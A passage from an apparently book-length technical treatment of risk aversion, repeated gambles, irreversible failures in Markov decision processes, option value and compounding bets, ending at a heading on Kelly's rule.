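These values fit Samuelson's colleague, who refused one bet but wanted a hundred. (Thoma prints $4,004.56 for the hundred, but the sum over the binomial distribution comes to $4,154.77. The difference does not affect her argument.)

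Repetition makes such a person less cautious because the mean per play stays the same while the expected shortfall per play shrinks towards zero. When the total of n plays is roughly normal, the worse of two totals falls short of the mean by about 0.56 × σ√n on average, where σ is the standard deviation of one play. The gamble therefore becomes acceptable when n reaches about a third of the square of the spread-to-margin ratio (exactly, the square divided by π). For Samuelson's bet this is 9/π, or about 2.9, which agrees with the change of sign at three bets in the table.

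Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that giving up independence always creates situations in which a person would rather not have information. Suppose the colleague has committed himself to two bets and may add a third. Before he hears how the first two went, he wants the third because it raises his REU from −$12.50 to $9.40. Once he has heard, he faces a single bet from a known level of wealth, and he refuses it whatever the results were. If he expects to refuse the bet after hearing the results, he should be willing to pay almost $22 not to hear them until he has decided. An expected utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information of this kind.

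### Thoma's long-run argument

Almost everyone makes more than one risky choice in a lifetime. Thoma argues that, because of this, risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is not a true alternative to expected utility, at least for small stakes.

She imagines that the colleague is offered the bet once a day for a hundred days and learns the total only at the end. If he is a *resolute* chooser, he picks the best plan at the outset and carries it out. A hundred bets together are worth about $4,155 to him, so he accepts every day. If he is a *sophisticated* chooser, he predicts his own later choices and works backwards. He would refuse a single bet, so he will refuse the one on the last day. That makes the bet on the day before effectively a single bet too, so he will also refuse that one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. He ends up with nothing, although on the first day he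 would have paid up to $4,155 to bind himself to accepting all hundred.

Many defenders of alternatives to expected utility have therefore favoured resolute choice. Critics reply that it can require people to act against their present preferences, because the colleague would rather refuse the bet on the last day. Thoma adopts resolute choice for her argument, partly because people often manage to follow long-term plans, for example when they invest. She adds that sophisticated choosers may also accept the bets if they never know which one will be the last.

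Her other premise concerns how much of life to include in the calculation. Decision theorists call a description that includes everything relevant to the choice a *grand-world* problem. Nobody can work through one in full, but a common view is that a smaller calculation is rational only if the person has reason to think the full one would lead to the same choice. With REU, the two often lead to different choices. Thoma considers a commuter who chooses each day between a bicycle, which always takes the same time, and an unreliable train, with the same utilities as in Samuelson's bet. With r(p) = p², a resolute commuter who plans two days at a time cycles on both, and one who plans three days at a time takes the train on all three. A commuter who planned a whole life at once would be almost risk-neutral about commuting.

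If both premises hold, the colleague was wrong to refuse the single bet, even under the theory meant to justify his refusal. Thoma suggests he was probably already taking less favourable gambles by holding retirement savings in stocks. By the figures above, even someone who holds only one other independent bet of the same size should want this one, because it raises their REU from −$25 to −$12.50.

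A defender of REU could let people choose how far ahead to plan, or let them decide from case to case whether to be resolute. Thoma objects that the same risk function would then fit almost any behaviour, so it would give a person little guidance and no longer describe a stable attitude to risk.

### How many decisions the argument needs

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, extends the argument to expected utility with a concave utility function, but argues that the argument fails against both theories. His main example is a choice between two donations of $50. One cures one person of blindness for certain, while the other has a 1% chance of curing 101 people and otherwise cures nobody. This pair of gambles earlier needed about a million plays before averaging favoured the one with the higher mean. Wilkinson assumes that each further cure is equally valuable, so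 the second donation has a slightly higher expected value.

Some disagreements between expected reward and risk-aware objectives persist however often the choice is repeated. If one option is a certain cure and the other is an even chance of two cures or none, both average one cure, but a risk-averse person prefers the certain cure at any number of repetitions. The exponential utility functions of the previous section also rank the options the same way regardless of repetition.

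For expected utility, Wilkinson states that a long enough series makes the option with the higher mean preferable whenever the person's absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with the amount they have, but this is too strong. A person with the utility function u(v) = −e^(−v) − e^(−2v) has absolute risk aversion that falls steadily from 2 towards 1, yet they would refuse any number of tosses of a fair coin that pays +2 or −1, even though each toss has a mean of 0.5. Each toss multiplies the expected value of e^(−v) by about 1.43 and that of e^(−2v) by about 3.70, so every additional toss lowers the person's expected utility. Wilkinson's proof relies on very bad results becoming improbable, and here the harm they do grows faster than their probability shrinks. Hammarlid's condition on losses, from the previous section, excludes such cases.

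The more practical difficulty is that we can't tell from a limit theorem how long a series has to be. Wilkinson's preprint gives, for several attitudes to risk, the number of repetitions at which the risky donation becomes better, but some of these figures are far too low.

| Attitude to risk | Repetitions in the preprint | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, u(v) = √v | 2,540 | about 2,500 |
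| Expected utility, u(v) = ln(v + 1) | 5,060 | about 5,000 |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 11 | about 321,000 |
| REU, r(p) = p⁴ | 55 | about 1.07 million |

The recalculated figures for expected utility use a second-order approximation, and the small differences are within its error. The recalculated REU figures use the normal approximation. Eleven repetitions are too few, which can be shown without any approximation. After eleven risky donations, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them has cured anyone, and their REU with r(p) = p² is about 1.1, against 11 for the certain cures. The preprint also gives the risky donation an REU of about 10,100 after 10,000 repetitions, but that is its expected value. Its REU is about 9,530, less than the 10,000 cures that the safe donation guarantees.

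These corrections strengthen Wilkinson's case that a human life may be too short for the theories to converge. He argued that this would happen for people with extreme attitudes to risk, but it happens even with the moderate function p². A donor with that function who made this choice every day would need about 880 years before the risky donation became the better policy, compared with three days for Samuelson's bet. Thoma's argument is therefore strong for gambles with a good expected gain and a modest spread of outcomes, and weak for long shots that barely improve on a safe alternative.

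### Rare decisions and high stakes

Many important choices never recur. Wilkinson mentions Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill. Thoma had suggested that the lack of repetition may not matter much when the stakes are small, because a long series of different gambles should have a similar effect to many repetitions of the same one.

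This can be right, because independent risks from other decisions make the spread of any one gamble matter less. But those risks combined may have to be very large. Suppose a person with r(p) = p² chooses between the two donations once, and otherwise faces only independent coin flips that each cure two people or none. The risky donation becomes better only when there are about eight million of these flips.

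The stakes also matter, because for any fixed amount of other risk, high enough stakes bring the original caution back. After 10,000 such flips, the total has a standard deviation of 100. Someone who expects that much other variation should accept an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10, which adds almost nothing to the overall spread. They should still refuse an even chance of gaining 2,000 or losing 1,000, because it would lower their REU by about 220.

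Thoma's claim concerns small stakes, so she need not deny this. Wilkinson replies that a theory can be a real alternative even if it differs only in the rare choices with enormous consequences, since those choices are the most important to get right. That seems correct, and it matters for planning without a restart, where the choice often has the highest stakes the planner will ever face.

### The last decisions in a sequence

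Wilkinson also considers people who are not resolute. Thoma's sophisticated colleague refuses every bet because the alternative is riskless, so his predicted later choices add no other risk. If the safer option is slightly risky, the risks from later choices accumulate. Wilkinson replaces the certain cure with a 90% chance of one cure. A sophisticated person who expects to choose this option in enough later decisions will prefer the 1% chance of 101 cures now. With r(p) = p², this requires about 740,000 remaining decisions.

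A sophisticated person becomes more cautious toward the end of the sequence, because they have few later risks to take into account and judge each gamble almost in isolation. Wilkinson compares this to the usual advice to move savings into safer investments before retirement. By this reasoning, the advice would make sense even for someone who values every dollar equally.

His final reply is that a theory can still justify everyday caution if it assigns people more extreme risk functions. He thinks these attitudes are not really extreme, because they produce only mild caution in each decision once the person has taken the whole sequence into account. But they imply severe caution about other gambles. Someone with utility proportional to money and a risk function of the form p^k would refuse Samuelson's bet as part of a fixed series of a hundred only if k were above 1,500. That person would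 value a 99.9% chance of a million dollars, with nothing otherwise, at less than $225,000. Explaining small-stakes caution by a concave utility function has a similar problem, since it also requires absurd caution about larger gambles.

So neither side has satisfactorily explained why someone should refuse one small favourable bet when their life is full of other risks. In *Rational risk-aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) argue that no existing theory of rational choice handles risk adequately, and that expected utility theory forbids a range of reasonable preferences.

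### Experiments on single and repeated gambles

Psychologists have tested whether people follow expected utility more closely when they will play a gamble many times. One test uses two related choices. The first is between a certain $60 and an 80% chance of $100. The second is between a 25% chance of $60 and a 20% chance of $100. Dividing all the chances of winning by four should not change the preference, according to the independence axiom, yet many people take the certain $60 in the first choice and the chance of $100 in the second. This is the *certainty effect*. A similar *possibility effect* appears when the second choice involves very small chances, such as 2% against 1%. (REU with r(p) = p² does not explain either effect, because dividing both probabilities by the same number leaves the ratio of their squares unchanged.)

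Keren and Wagenaar (1987), in *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, gave such choices to separate groups of participants. Some would play the gamble once, and others would play it ten times in the first study or a hundred times in the second. With a 99% chance in place of certainty, the certainty effect disappeared when participants would play ten times. The possibility effect disappeared when they would play a hundred times. Among participants who would play once, the odds of choosing the gamble with the higher mean were nearly eight times as high when the chances of winning were tiny as when they were large. Among those who would play a hundred times, the odds were about the same whether the chances of winning were tiny or large.

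Later experiments found a smaller change, and both the certainty effect and the possibility effect remained substantial in repeated play. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay and colleagues, 2016) reports seven studies with 1, 10 or 100 plays and combines them with the earlier results. The odds ratio for the certainty effect fell from about 7.3 in single play to 2.9 in repeated play, and the odds ratio for the possibility effect fell from about 10.3 to 3.8.

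In one of the seven studies, participants played for real money. Some learned that a hundred plays of the safe option would pay $6 in total, while a hundred plays of the risky one would pay about $8, with a 90% chance of between $7.30 and $8.60. Of the 45 people who saw this, 26 still took the safe option. That choice is hard to defend as caution, since the risky option had a 99.9996% chance of paying more. DeKay and colleagues suspect that many participants ignored the number of plays because it was the same for both options.

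People respond similarly to bets that, like Samuelson's, carry a possible loss. In a 1992 experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky, 43% of participants accepted a favourable bet when it would be played once, and 63% accepted it when it would be played several times. Physicians and students in the study were also more likely to recommend a risky but favourable treatment for chronic knee pain if the patient would have it repeatedly. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, found that many people who declined a series of bets accepted it after seeing the distribution of its total payoff. They also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns.

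Deciding for a group of patients does not seem to affect people's choices in the same way as a series of bets for one person. In 1990, Redelmeier and Tversky compared medical judgments about an individual with judgments about many similar patients. In a scenario about women with a blood condition, students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment with a favourable average outcome when deciding for one woman than when deciding for many, the opposite of what we would expect from the averaging argument. A team led by Michael DeKay could not reproduce the result in 2000. Even if the result were reliable, it would not be clear that participants should add outcomes across patients, because one woman's recovery does not help another who suffers a side effect.

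A recent replication also casts doubt on how much it helps to decide on several bets together. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, offered 896 Americans a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $40 or losing $25, available on five consecutive days. Half decided on all five bets at once, and 62.9% of them took the first. The other half decided only on the first day's bet, and 58.9% took it. The difference was not statistically significant, although it had been in an earlier classroom study with 143 participants. Wong and Feldman point out that people taking a single online survey may not have believed four more decisions would follow.

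None of this can show directly whether refusing a single bet is rational. Keren (1991), in *Additional tests of utility theory under unique and repeated conditions*, says that utility theory fundamentally assumes long-run considerations play no part, so people should treat unique and repeated gambles alike. But the theory applies utility to the total, and Ross's results showed that many utility functions rank a hundred plays differently from one. A person who takes more risk when the plays add up may therefore still be following expected utility. The certainty effect in single play is better evidence that people violate the theory, but a critic of the independence axiom can regard it as evidence against the theory instead.

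Benartzi and Thaler's finding is better evidence of mistakes, because people changed their answer after learning something true about the same gamble. This suggests that they had refused the series because they misjudged its risk, but not that they were wrong to refuse a single play, whose two possible results they could already see.

Another choice that Wong and Feldman replicated shows the clearest error in these experiments. Participants chose between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. At the same time, they chose between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. About 61% took the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When other participants saw the combined amounts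 for each pair, 93% chose the second pair. When they saw each pair as one option but had to add up the amounts themselves, only 36% did. Expected reward, expected utility and REU all favour the second pair, because each outcome is $10 better at the same odds. Refusing Samuelson's bet is different, because the person who refuses ends up better off half the time.

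## Failures that cannot be undone, and what expected value already counts

A single run of a plan can contain thousands of decisions, so a planner that can never start over may still get plenty of repetition if the process keeps returning to the same situations. A permanent failure ends that repetition and removes all the reward that later steps would have brought. An expected return that covers the whole run already includes that lost reward.

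### Which states a plan can return to

Fixing a policy turns a Markov decision process into a *Markov chain*, which moves between states with set probabilities. If there are finitely many states, some may be *transient*, meaning that the chain eventually stops visiting them. The rest belong to *recurrent classes*. Once the chain enters a recurrent class, it never leaves and keeps returning to every state in that class.

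Researchers classify decision processes by the chains their policies can produce. A process is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) defines a *weakly communicating* process the same way, except that it may also have states that are transient under every policy, such as the first set-up of a new machine. A process is *unichain* if every fixed policy produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with transient states as well. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) calls every other process *multichain*, but *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) counts unichain processes as multichain too.

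A process can be communicating and still be multichain, because communicating requires only that some policy connect each pair of states, while the unichain condition restricts every policy. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) gives the example of two separate processes joined by one action in each direction. A robot that can drive through a door between two rooms can get from anywhere to anywhere, but under the policy of staying in whichever room it is in, each room is a separate recurrent class.

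A permanent trap makes a process multichain if some policy can avoid it forever, because that policy has a recurrent class outside the trap. If every policy eventually leads to the same trap, the process is unichain. So the unichain condition doesn't guarantee that mistakes are reversible.

Most research on long-run average reward assumes a unichain process, according to *Optimal Nudging* (2015). John Tsitsiklis proved in 2007 that checking this assumption is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem.

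### How one run averages itself

The robot on the icy ramp earns 10 points for a delivery and falls on one day in ten if it always carries on over ice. In this version, a fall puts it in the workshop for the whole of the next day. Whenever the robot is back at the depot and ready to work, its prospects are the same as on its first morning, whatever has happened since.

With probability 0.9, the next such morning comes after one day and the robot earns 10 points. With probability 0.1, it comes after two days and the robot earns nothing. These stretches are independent and identically distributed, so the law of large numbers applies to them even though there is only one run. Over many stretches, the average reward per stretch approaches 9 points and the average length 1.1 days, so the robot's average approaches 9/1.1, or about 8.2 points a day. Turning back on ice would earn 8.8 points a day,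 so a single day in the workshop is enough to make turning back the better policy.

*The Law of Large numbers for Markov chains* proves the general result in the same way. The proof picks a state and shows that the times between visits to it are independent and identically distributed, so the share of time the chain spends in that state approaches 1 divided by the average time between visits. For the robot, this means it is ready for work on 1/1.1, or about 91%, of days. The hard step is showing that the chain starts afresh at each return, even though the return time is random.

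This weakens Moldovan and Abbeel's argument from one-off runs. A robot has only one ten-year working life, but if technicians can repair all its failures, that life contains thousands of independent trials, so its owner has about as much reason to rely on averages as someone who restarts a simulator every morning.

### Runs that settle in different places

When a run can settle in one of several regions it can't leave, its long-run average reward can differ from the expected average. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two actions. The first leads to a state worth 5 points a step forever. The second leads to a state worth 10 points a step forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth nothing.

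The second action has an expected long-run average of 9 points a step, but no single run averages 9. Nine runs in ten average 10 and the rest average 0, however long they last. The worst 5% of runs average 0 under the second action and 5 under the first. This is like letting a single toss decide all hundred of Samuelson's bets, because the outcome of the first step determines every later reward.

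Under a fixed policy, almost all runs that settle in the same recurrent class have the same long-run average, so the spread of long-run averages comes entirely from which class a run ends up in. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use this fact to replace each class with a single state whose reward is the class's long-run average, which reduces the problem to where a run settles. The planner can also compute, in polynomial time, the largest regions where it can stay and move around forever.

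They also consider a version in which the planner can collect 5 points a step for any number of steps before taking the second action. Suppose it must achieve an expected average of at least 6 and an average of at least 2 in the worst 5% of runs. It can do this by making one random choice at the start, to stay put for good with probability 3/4 or take the second action with probability 1/4. This gives an expected average of 6 and a worst-5% average of 2.5. But the planner has to remember its choice. If it instead takes the second action with some fixed probability at every step, however small, it will almost surely take it eventually, and one run in ten will end up with nothing.

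Santos and colleagues studied whether the number of runs a policy gets matters. For expected reward it never does, because the expected average over K runs is the same for every K. They then considered objectives that depend non-linearly on how often the process visits each state. If such an objective uses long-run frequencies and is continuous and bounded, the number of runs doesn't matter in a unichain process but can in a multichain one.

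One of their examples has a starting state and two states that the process can never leave. Suppose these two are sites that a patrol robot should watch equally, and its score is the sum of the squares of its shares of time at each site, where lower is better. A policy that picks a site by a fair coin toss and stays there forever scores 0.5 if the shares are first averaged over infinitely many runs. Each individual run scores 1, because the robot spends all its time at one site. If the shares are averaged over K runs, the expected score is 0.5 + 1/(2K), which is 0.55 for ten robots making one run each.

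A utility of the long-run average reward is also an objective of this form. In a unichain process, each policy has only one possible long-run average, so cautious and risk-neutral planners who prefer a higher average rank policies the same way.

These results concern endless runs, and a real run may be too short for them to apply. For example, suppose a robot works in one of two districts, earning 10 points a day in the first and nothing in the second, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of moving to the other. The process is unichain and every endless run averages 5 points a day. But over 1,000 days, the robot has about a 90% chance of never leaving the district where it started. Santos and colleagues found something similar when they added rare random jumps between all the states in their examples. The effect of the number of runs disappeared with long-run averages but remained with discounting,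 which gives most weight to the early steps.

### A robot that can be lost

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe another delivery robot. It earns 100 points for each delivery, minus 1 for every time step. The safe route takes 20 steps and always earns 80. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but it leads through a crowd. On average, someone in the crowd destroys the robot on one trip in a hundred. If a destroyed robot earns nothing for that trip, the direct route averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points.

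The direct route is better for a single trip. Over several trips, the planner also has to count the deliveries that a destroyed robot will never make. If the robot takes the direct route on all n trips, its expected total is

89.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ),

compared with 80n for the safe route. The direct total can never exceed 8,910, because the robot makes an average of only 99 deliveries before someone destroys it. If the robot must keep to one route throughout, the direct route has the higher expected total for up to 22 trips and the safe route for 23 or more.

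The planner can do better by changing route. Let V be the expected value of all the trips after the next one. The safe route is worth 80 + V, and the direct route is worth 0.99 × (90 + V), or 89.1 + 0.99V. The direct route earns an expected 9.1 more on the next trip but loses an expected 0.01V from later trips, so it is better only if V is below 910. Calculating backwards from the final trip gives a value of about 852 points for the last 10 trips and about 932.5 for the last 11. The best plan is therefore to take the safe route while 12 or more trips remain and the direct route for the last 11.

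| Number of trips | Direct throughout | Safe throughout | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1 | 80 | 89.1 |
| 11 | 932.5 | 880 | 932.5 |
| 22 | 1,767.5 | 1,760 | 1,812.5 |
| 23 | 1,838.9 | 1,840 | 1,892.5 |
| 100 | 5,648.7 | 8,000 | 8,052.5 |

The switch comes at 11 trips rather than 22 because 22 is the break-even point for a planner that must keep to one route, which has to balance the early trips against the late ones. Over 22 direct trips, the early ones risk too much future reward, and the gains on the late ones only just make up for it.

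The plan for the last 11 trips assumes that the robot is worthless afterwards. If the owner could sell it for more than 910 points at the end, the safe route would be better on every trip.

Now suppose the owner can replace a destroyed robot before the next trip, with c points deducted for each replacement. The direct route then earns 89.1 − 0.01c per trip on average, which is more than 80 only if c is below 910. If c is 500, the direct route earns 84.1 on average. Replacement also returns the process to the same state after every loss, so over a long run the average reward per trip again approaches its expected value.

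The threshold is 910 with or without a replacement, because it is the extra gain from the direct route divided by the chance of losing the robot (9.1/0.01). If the robot is destroyed, the owner loses either the price of a replacement or the value of the remaining trips, whichever is smaller, since nobody would pay more for a new robot than it could still earn. Without a replacement, the owner loses the full value of those trips. When the robot is destroyed on the first of 100 planned trips, that is about 7,970 points in future deliveries, almost nine times the threshold. The same division gives the icy ramp's threshold of 2 points (0.2/0.1).

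Discounting can hide this loss. If the planner multiplies rewards by 0.9 for every trip of delay, always taking the safe route is worth 800 points, and always attempting the direct route is worth about 817. A planner that maximises expected discounted return will therefore send the robot through the crowd every time, until someone destroys it. Above a discount factor of about 0.919, the planner prefers the safe route. A factor of 0.9 makes sense if the work has a one in ten chance of ending after each trip anyway. If the factor is only there to keep the sum finite, it removes most of the future reward that the robot would lose by being destroyed.

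### Averages over time and averages over runs

Baumann and colleagues use the robot to argue that expected value can be a poor objective for a single agent. They call a reward process *ergodic* if the average over infinitely many runs at any given step equals the *time average*, the average along one endless run. If the two differ, they argue, the expected value gives little information about how an individual agent will do over time.

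They prove two theorems for processes with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and rewards that depend only on the action and the transition. The first covers a chain that can get from any state to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. If the starting state is drawn from its long-run distribution, the average over runs equals the time average at every step. The second theorem drops the condition on the starting state and allows transient states, as long as the policy's chain has only one recurrent class. The average over runs then approaches the time average as the number of steps grows.

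Baumann and colleagues say that an absorbing state such as the wrecked robot breaks their assumption that the chain can reach any state from any other, but only their first theorem needs this assumption. If a robot always takes the direct route, its chain has only one recurrent class, the wreck, so the second theorem applies. The average reward over all robots on trip t is 89.1 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, which falls below 80 on the twelfth trip and approaches zero. Each robot's time-average reward also approaches zero.

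The 89-point average therefore applies only to the next trip of a robot that still works. If an owner sent out a thousand robots for a hundred trips each, the average total per robot would be about 5,649 points on the direct route and exactly 8,000 on the safe one. Averaging over runs shows the danger just as well as following one robot does. Baumann and colleagues question the textbook objective, the expected sum of rewards over a fixed horizon, but for any horizon of 23 trips or more, that objective already ranks always taking the safe route above always taking the direct one.

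Under their stricter definition, the direct route does produce a non-ergodic process, because the average over runs on the first trip is 89.1 and the time average is zero. But so would a robot that harmlessly spent its first day charging and then earned 80 points on every trip. The second theorem doesn't cover the policy of always taking the safe route, because the chain for that policy has two recurrent classes, one for a working robot and one for a wrecked robot. Yet a robot that starts out working is never wrecked under this policy and earns 80 on every trip, so its two averages agree. Baumann and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

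The time average can also fail to distinguish better policies from worse ones where expected lifetime return succeeds. Suppose the safe route has a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot. The robot is then eventually destroyed under every policy, so every policy has a time average of zero. The expected lifetime return is 79,920 points for the safe route and 8,910 for the direct one.

In another example from Baumann and colleagues, the owner may deploy the robot in either a small town or a big city, which have different risks. They warn that a policy that maximises expected reward over both possibilities may be best in neither. This can happen if the robot doesn't know where it is. If it does know, its location is part of the state, and maximising expected reward will pick the best route in each place. Their coin game, in which gains and losses multiply, is a better example of how the expected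 result can diverge from that of a typical run, and it contains no trap.

### What remains for risk aversion

When 12 or more trips remain, the safe route has a higher expected total and less risk, so a cautious owner and a risk-neutral one will both choose it. They can disagree only about the last 11 trips.

Taking the direct route on all 11 trips earns an average of 52.5 points more in total than taking the safe one. It has a 10.5% chance of losing the robot and a 9.6% chance of earning less than the 880 points that the safe route guarantees. An owner who never takes the direct route gives up less than 1% of the expected total for 100 trips. Always taking it because its average per trip is higher would reduce that total by about 30%.

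Milder caution delays the switch to the direct route. Suppose an owner follows Buchak's theory from the previous section, with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to points. The chance of surviving m direct trips is 0.99ᵐ, but this owner weights it as 0.99²ᵐ, or 0.9801ᵐ, as a risk-neutral owner would if each trip had a 1.99% chance of destroying the robot. The cautious owner therefore takes the direct route only for the last 5 trips. Compared with the risk-neutral plan, this lowers the average score by about 16 points and more than halves the chance of losing the robot, to 4.9%.

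Risk aversion matters more when a robot has to keep to one route for all 22 trips. The direct route has an expected advantage of only 7.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 497. Squaring the ratio of the standard deviation to the advantage gives about 4,400, so the owner would need thousands of robots for the direct route's higher average to show reliably. With only one robot, even a slightly risk-averse owner would prefer the safe route.

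If a process has no traps and keeps returning to the same states, its long-run average reward is practically certain, so being risk-averse about that average makes practically no difference. Rewards at individual steps still vary, though. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) applies a measure of risk to the reward at each step and averages the results over time. In one of its tasks, an agent chooses between a blue world with the higher average reward and a red world whose bad steps are less bad. The agent learned to stay in the blue world when it was risk-neutral, and moved to the red world as the researchers made it more risk-averse.

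This caution is wrong for someone who cares only about total reward, because over a long run the blue world almost surely yields more. It makes sense if a bad step does harm that later good steps can't make up for, as when each late delivery is for a different customer. Rojas and Lee assume either that the policy's chain has a single recurrent class or that the process is communicating, so their method doesn't address the choice between a safe region and a permanent trap.

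### Paying to keep a choice open

Irreversible choices have a further disadvantage if the planner expects to learn something useful later. Economists have studied this disadvantage since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974). A standard example is a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. Clearing is permanent, but an owner who preserves the forest now can still clear it later.

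Suppose farmland earns 60 in each of two periods. The standing forest is worth 40 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 150 with probability 0.3, perhaps because a plant in it turns out to have medical uses, and 10 otherwise, so its expected value is 52.

Clearing the forest now earns 120. Committing to preserve it for both periods is worth 40 + 52 = 92, so an owner who compares only these two plans will clear it. But the owner can also wait for a period, learn what the forest is worth, and then preserve it if the value is high and clear it if the value is low. This is worth

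40 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 60 = 127.

Waiting is 7 better than clearing, even for a risk-neutral owner. Economists call this gain *quasi-option value*. The chapter *Quasi-option value* in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis defines it as the increase in expected benefits from waiting, compared with the better of the two immediate commitments. It differs from option value, an older idea in environmental economics that applies when people are risk-averse.

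The result depends on both learning and irreversibility.

| Situation | Clear now | Keep the forest for now |
|---|---|---|
| The owner learns nothing before the second period | 120 | 100 |
| The owner learns the value, and clearing is permanent | 120 | 127 |
| The owner learns the value, and restoring the forest is free | 147 | 127 |

If the owner learns nothing, waiting only delays the income from farming. If restoration is free, the owner should clear the forest now and restore it if it proves valuable. The owner would pay up to 20 in advance for the option of free restoration, since it raises the value of the best plan from 127 to 147.

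If the forest can instead be restored for a price, the calculation is the same as for replacing the robot. Clearing now earns 20 more in the first period, and the owner will want the forest back with probability 0.3. So clearing now is better only if restoration costs less than 20/0.3, or about 67.

A planner that works backwards through a Markov decision process counts quasi-option value automatically, as long as the states record what it has learned. It misses this value only if it compares plans fixed in advance, such as always preserving or always clearing. The robot's owner would make a smaller mistake of this kind by choosing one route for all 100 trips, which would forfeit the 52.5 points from changing route near the end.

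Arrow and Fisher's conclusion doesn't hold in every model. It is most secure when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits are proportional to the amount preserved. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the prospect of learning favours flexible choices in more cases than economists had recognised. But this effect fails for people who are very unwilling to let their consumption vary between periods.

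The size of the effect also varies greatly between cases. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a 2008 survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement, though only 158 people took part.

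Waiting can be irreversible. Governments that delay action on climate change avoid spending money they could not recover, but the climate keeps warming, and some of the resulting damage may be permanent. Planners can use expected value to compare these two losses only if they have some idea of how likely each one is.

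## When gains and losses multiply

A process that keeps returning to the same situation gives even a single run many independent trials. An investor who reinvests each year's proceeds does not get this benefit. Even without hitting a trap, the investor never restarts, because a bad year leaves less to invest in every later one. The yearly results multiply instead of adding, so the averaging argument no longer applies to the total.

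### A favourable game that usually loses

In the coin game mentioned earlier, heads adds 50% to a player's money and tails removes 40%. Suppose the player starts with $100 and leaves everything in for 100 rounds. The average gain is 5% a round, so the expected final amount is $100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about $13,150. But the median run has 50 heads and 50 tails. One head and one tail together leave 90% of the money, so this run ends with $100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 52 cents. It loses about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

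To finish ahead, the player needs at least 56 heads, which happens in about 14% of runs. Only about 1% of runs reach the mean. More than half of the mean comes from runs with 71 heads or more, which occur about once in 62,000 runs. If the player could restart with $100 after every hundred rounds and add up the results, the average per run would eventually approach $13,150. But the square of the spread-to-margin ratio for a hundred-round run is about 21 million, so the player would need millions of restarts to get close to it.

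Unlike in the delivery robot example, counting later losses does not change the plan here. With n rounds to go, each dollar has an expected final value of up to 1.05ⁿ dollars, however many dollars the player has. A planner that works backwards to maximise expected wealth will therefore stake everything in every round. This plan is right if the player values final wealth in proportion to its size.

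A more extreme case is a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses it. A player who stakes everything each round gains 2% a round on average. After ten rounds, the player has 1,024 times the original money with a probability of about 0.12%, and otherwise has nothing. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 7.2 times the original amount, but all of it comes from the chance of winning all 100 rounds, which is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰.

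The growth of a biological lineage can compound, as money does. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* compares a gambler who divides a bankroll among racehorses with a lineage of organisms that spreads its bets over several possible environments. A gambler who maximises expected wealth instead puts everything on one horse and is ruined the first time it loses.

### The stake that grows fastest

Now let the player stake a fraction f of the money in each round and keep the rest aside. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so one of each multiplies it by

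(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f².

Over many rounds, heads and tails come up about equally often, so the typical growth factor per round is the square root of this expression. The expression is largest when 0.1 − 0.4f = 0, which gives f = 1/4. It then equals 1.0125, so wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round. At f = 1/2, the expression equals 1 and wealth typically stays level. With any larger stake, wealth typically shrinks.

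| Fraction staked | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | $186 | $159 | 82% |
| One quarter | $346 | $186 | 69% |
| One half | $1,181 | $100 | 46% |
| Everything | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

The same method works for any bet that gains b per dollar staked with probability p and otherwise loses a per dollar. The long-run growth rate is p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − af), and setting its derivative to zero gives

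f = p/a − (1 − p)/b.

For a double-or-nothing bet, a and b are both 1 and the fraction is 2p − 1, the form given in *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*. With a 51% chance of winning, the player should stake 2% of their wealth, which then typically grows by 0.02% a round and doubles in about 3,500 rounds.

### What Kelly's rule guarantees

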